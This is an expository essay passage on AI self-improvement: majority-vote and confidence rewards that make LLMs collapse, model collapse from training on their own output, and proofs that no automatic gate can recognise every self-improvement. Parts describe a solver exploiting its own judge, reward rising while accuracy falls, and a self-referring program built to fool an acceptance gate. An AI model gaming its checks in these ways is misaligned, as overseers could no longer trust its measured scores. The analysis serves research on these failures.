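A learner's need for outside information also depends on what it doesn't yet know. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) defines the bit-equivalent of a level of reward as the least information about an unknown environment that an agent needs to reach that level on average. An agent that can choose among only 1,024 actions never needs more than 10 bits, because 10 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep gaining useful information at a steady rate.

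By that definition, a proof system with public rules isn't open-ended, even if the learner will never run out of theorems to prove, because the definition counts only what an agent must find out and not what it must calculate from the rules.

### When the model also marks the answers

In Absolute Zero, the model writes the problems and Python marks the answers. Other methods let the model mark its own answers too. Some use majority voting, where the model attempts a question many times and the attempts that end in its most common answer earn the reward. Others reward the model for being confident in what it writes.

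He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed where such rewards lead. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for changing the model. The best that one round of training can do for the reward, after allowing for the penalty, is to raise p to

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

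This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 40%, three full rounds would raise it to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates produce only part of that increase. But He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model is right on 40% of its attempts and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. Training it by majority vote will make it right every time. If it is right on 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer on 40%, the same training will make it wrong every time. As with the chess models that outplayed their weak teachers, voting removes mistakes only if they are scattered rather than shared.

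He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained with the real answer key on three competition tests. Then its test accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of internal reward and varied four training settings. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable ones failed after roughly 1,000 steps. Models rewarded for the probability of their own text drifted towards very short answers, while those rewarded for low entropy often padded their answers with repetition.

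When the model was trained on one problem at a time, its answer changed from wrong to right on two of 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it had favoured at the start.

With 32 or 128 training problems the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. A small set seems to change the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour much. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. Training on 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong still improved the model's results on a separate test. The majority's answers can't explain that improvement, so it must come from a more general change, such as more consistent reasoning.

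He and colleagues also used the collapse to compare models. They counted how many steps each model could train on majority votes before fewer than 1% of its rewards agreed with the real key. OLMo-2 lasted 34 steps and later gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from training with the real key, while Qwen3-8B lasted 383 steps and gained 17.1 points. Across seven models, those that lasted longer generally gained more from the key, so the count is a rough measure of what a model brings to training.

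Self-marking can work. In the number game Countdown, the same model wrote solutions and then judged whether they were correct. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200, when the solver seemed to be exploiting them, but they then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, though finding one is hard. The check helped because it could reject a wrong answer even if the model was confident in it, which can't happen when confidence is the reward.

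### A ceiling and a criterion

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a more general reason why a model can't improve simply by training on its own output. Let Q be the model's distribution over texts and R its successor's. If the successor trains to predict texts drawn from Q, its average loss is

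H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's texts and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The successor can't change H(Q). It can reduce D to zero by making R identical to Q, so the best possible result of self-imitation is a copy.

A copy made from a limited number of samples is slightly worse than the original. In a simplified model where each generation consists of N samples from the one before, the expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, half of the expected diversity is lost after about 700 generations.

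Outside data can prevent this even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. If the shares in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model's distribution still converges to the true one, ignoring sampling error. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The cumulative effect of the outside data matters more than its share in any one round.

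Zenil and colleagues accept the data processing inequality and argue that people expect too much of it. It sets a ceiling for every method but doesn't say which method will get anywhere near it. In their example, a row of n cells has a 1 in one unknown cell and zeros elsewhere. The whole row fixes the position, but a learner with time to inspect only b cells gets

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b) bits.

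With 1,024 cells, a learner gains about 0.01 bits by inspecting one cell, 5.5 bits by inspecting half, and the full 10 bits by inspecting all of them. The maximum is always 10 bits, and how close the learner gets depends on how many cells it can inspect.

They conclude that a model needs a criterion from outside itself to improve, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or an experiment. A system can write all its own problems and attempts without human involvement, as long as an independent check can detect its errors.

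The obvious objection is that majority voting produced early gains even though the model supplied that criterion too. Zenil and colleagues could reply that voting differs from imitation because it favours one answer over the others, which may help or harm. The results of He and colleagues fit that reply, since voting helped as long as the models' most common answers tended to be right. An independent criterion therefore seems necessary for lasting improvement, but not for every improvement.

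### Can a gate recognise every improvement?

The criterion becomes harder to fix when a system rewrites itself and an automatic gate decides whether to accept the new version. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can always reach a decision and accept a new program exactly when it scores higher than the old one. This holds even for a very simple measure of quality, where a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise.

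Suppose such a gate exists and the old program scores 0. Someone writes a new program that first runs the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts, the new program outputs 0, which is no improvement. If the gate rejects, the new program outputs 1, which is an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

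The result also holds for a system that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, if there is one. No such system can always succeed. Letting the gate toss coins and make mistakes up to a third of the time doesn't help, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a program that fools it, but such a program still exists.

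The impossibility no longer applies if the gate tests a known number of proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and counts only what a program does within T steps. The gate can then run everything and pick out any program that scores higher. The self-referring trick fails because running the gate takes more than T steps, so a program that runs the gate inside itself can't finish in time.

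This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while true performance falls. For example, a program solves all ten of its tasks, but none within the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but makes it fail another. After five updates its measured score is 5, and it solves five tasks instead of ten. This can happen without any program exploiting the gate. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

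A gate can also require a checked proof that the new program is better before accepting an update. If the proof system is sound, the gate never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. To show that the new program scores higher, the proof must show that the old one scores 0, and sometimes the old one scores 0 because it runs forever. No fixed, sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

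These are worst-case results, and the mathematics behind them is mostly decades old, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. They also wrote their three main theorems in Lean, so a proof checker has confirmed that no automatic gate can recognise every improvement. A system may still be able to improve itself, and a gate may still work well on the updates it is likely to see. The results don't apply to a gate that consults a person.
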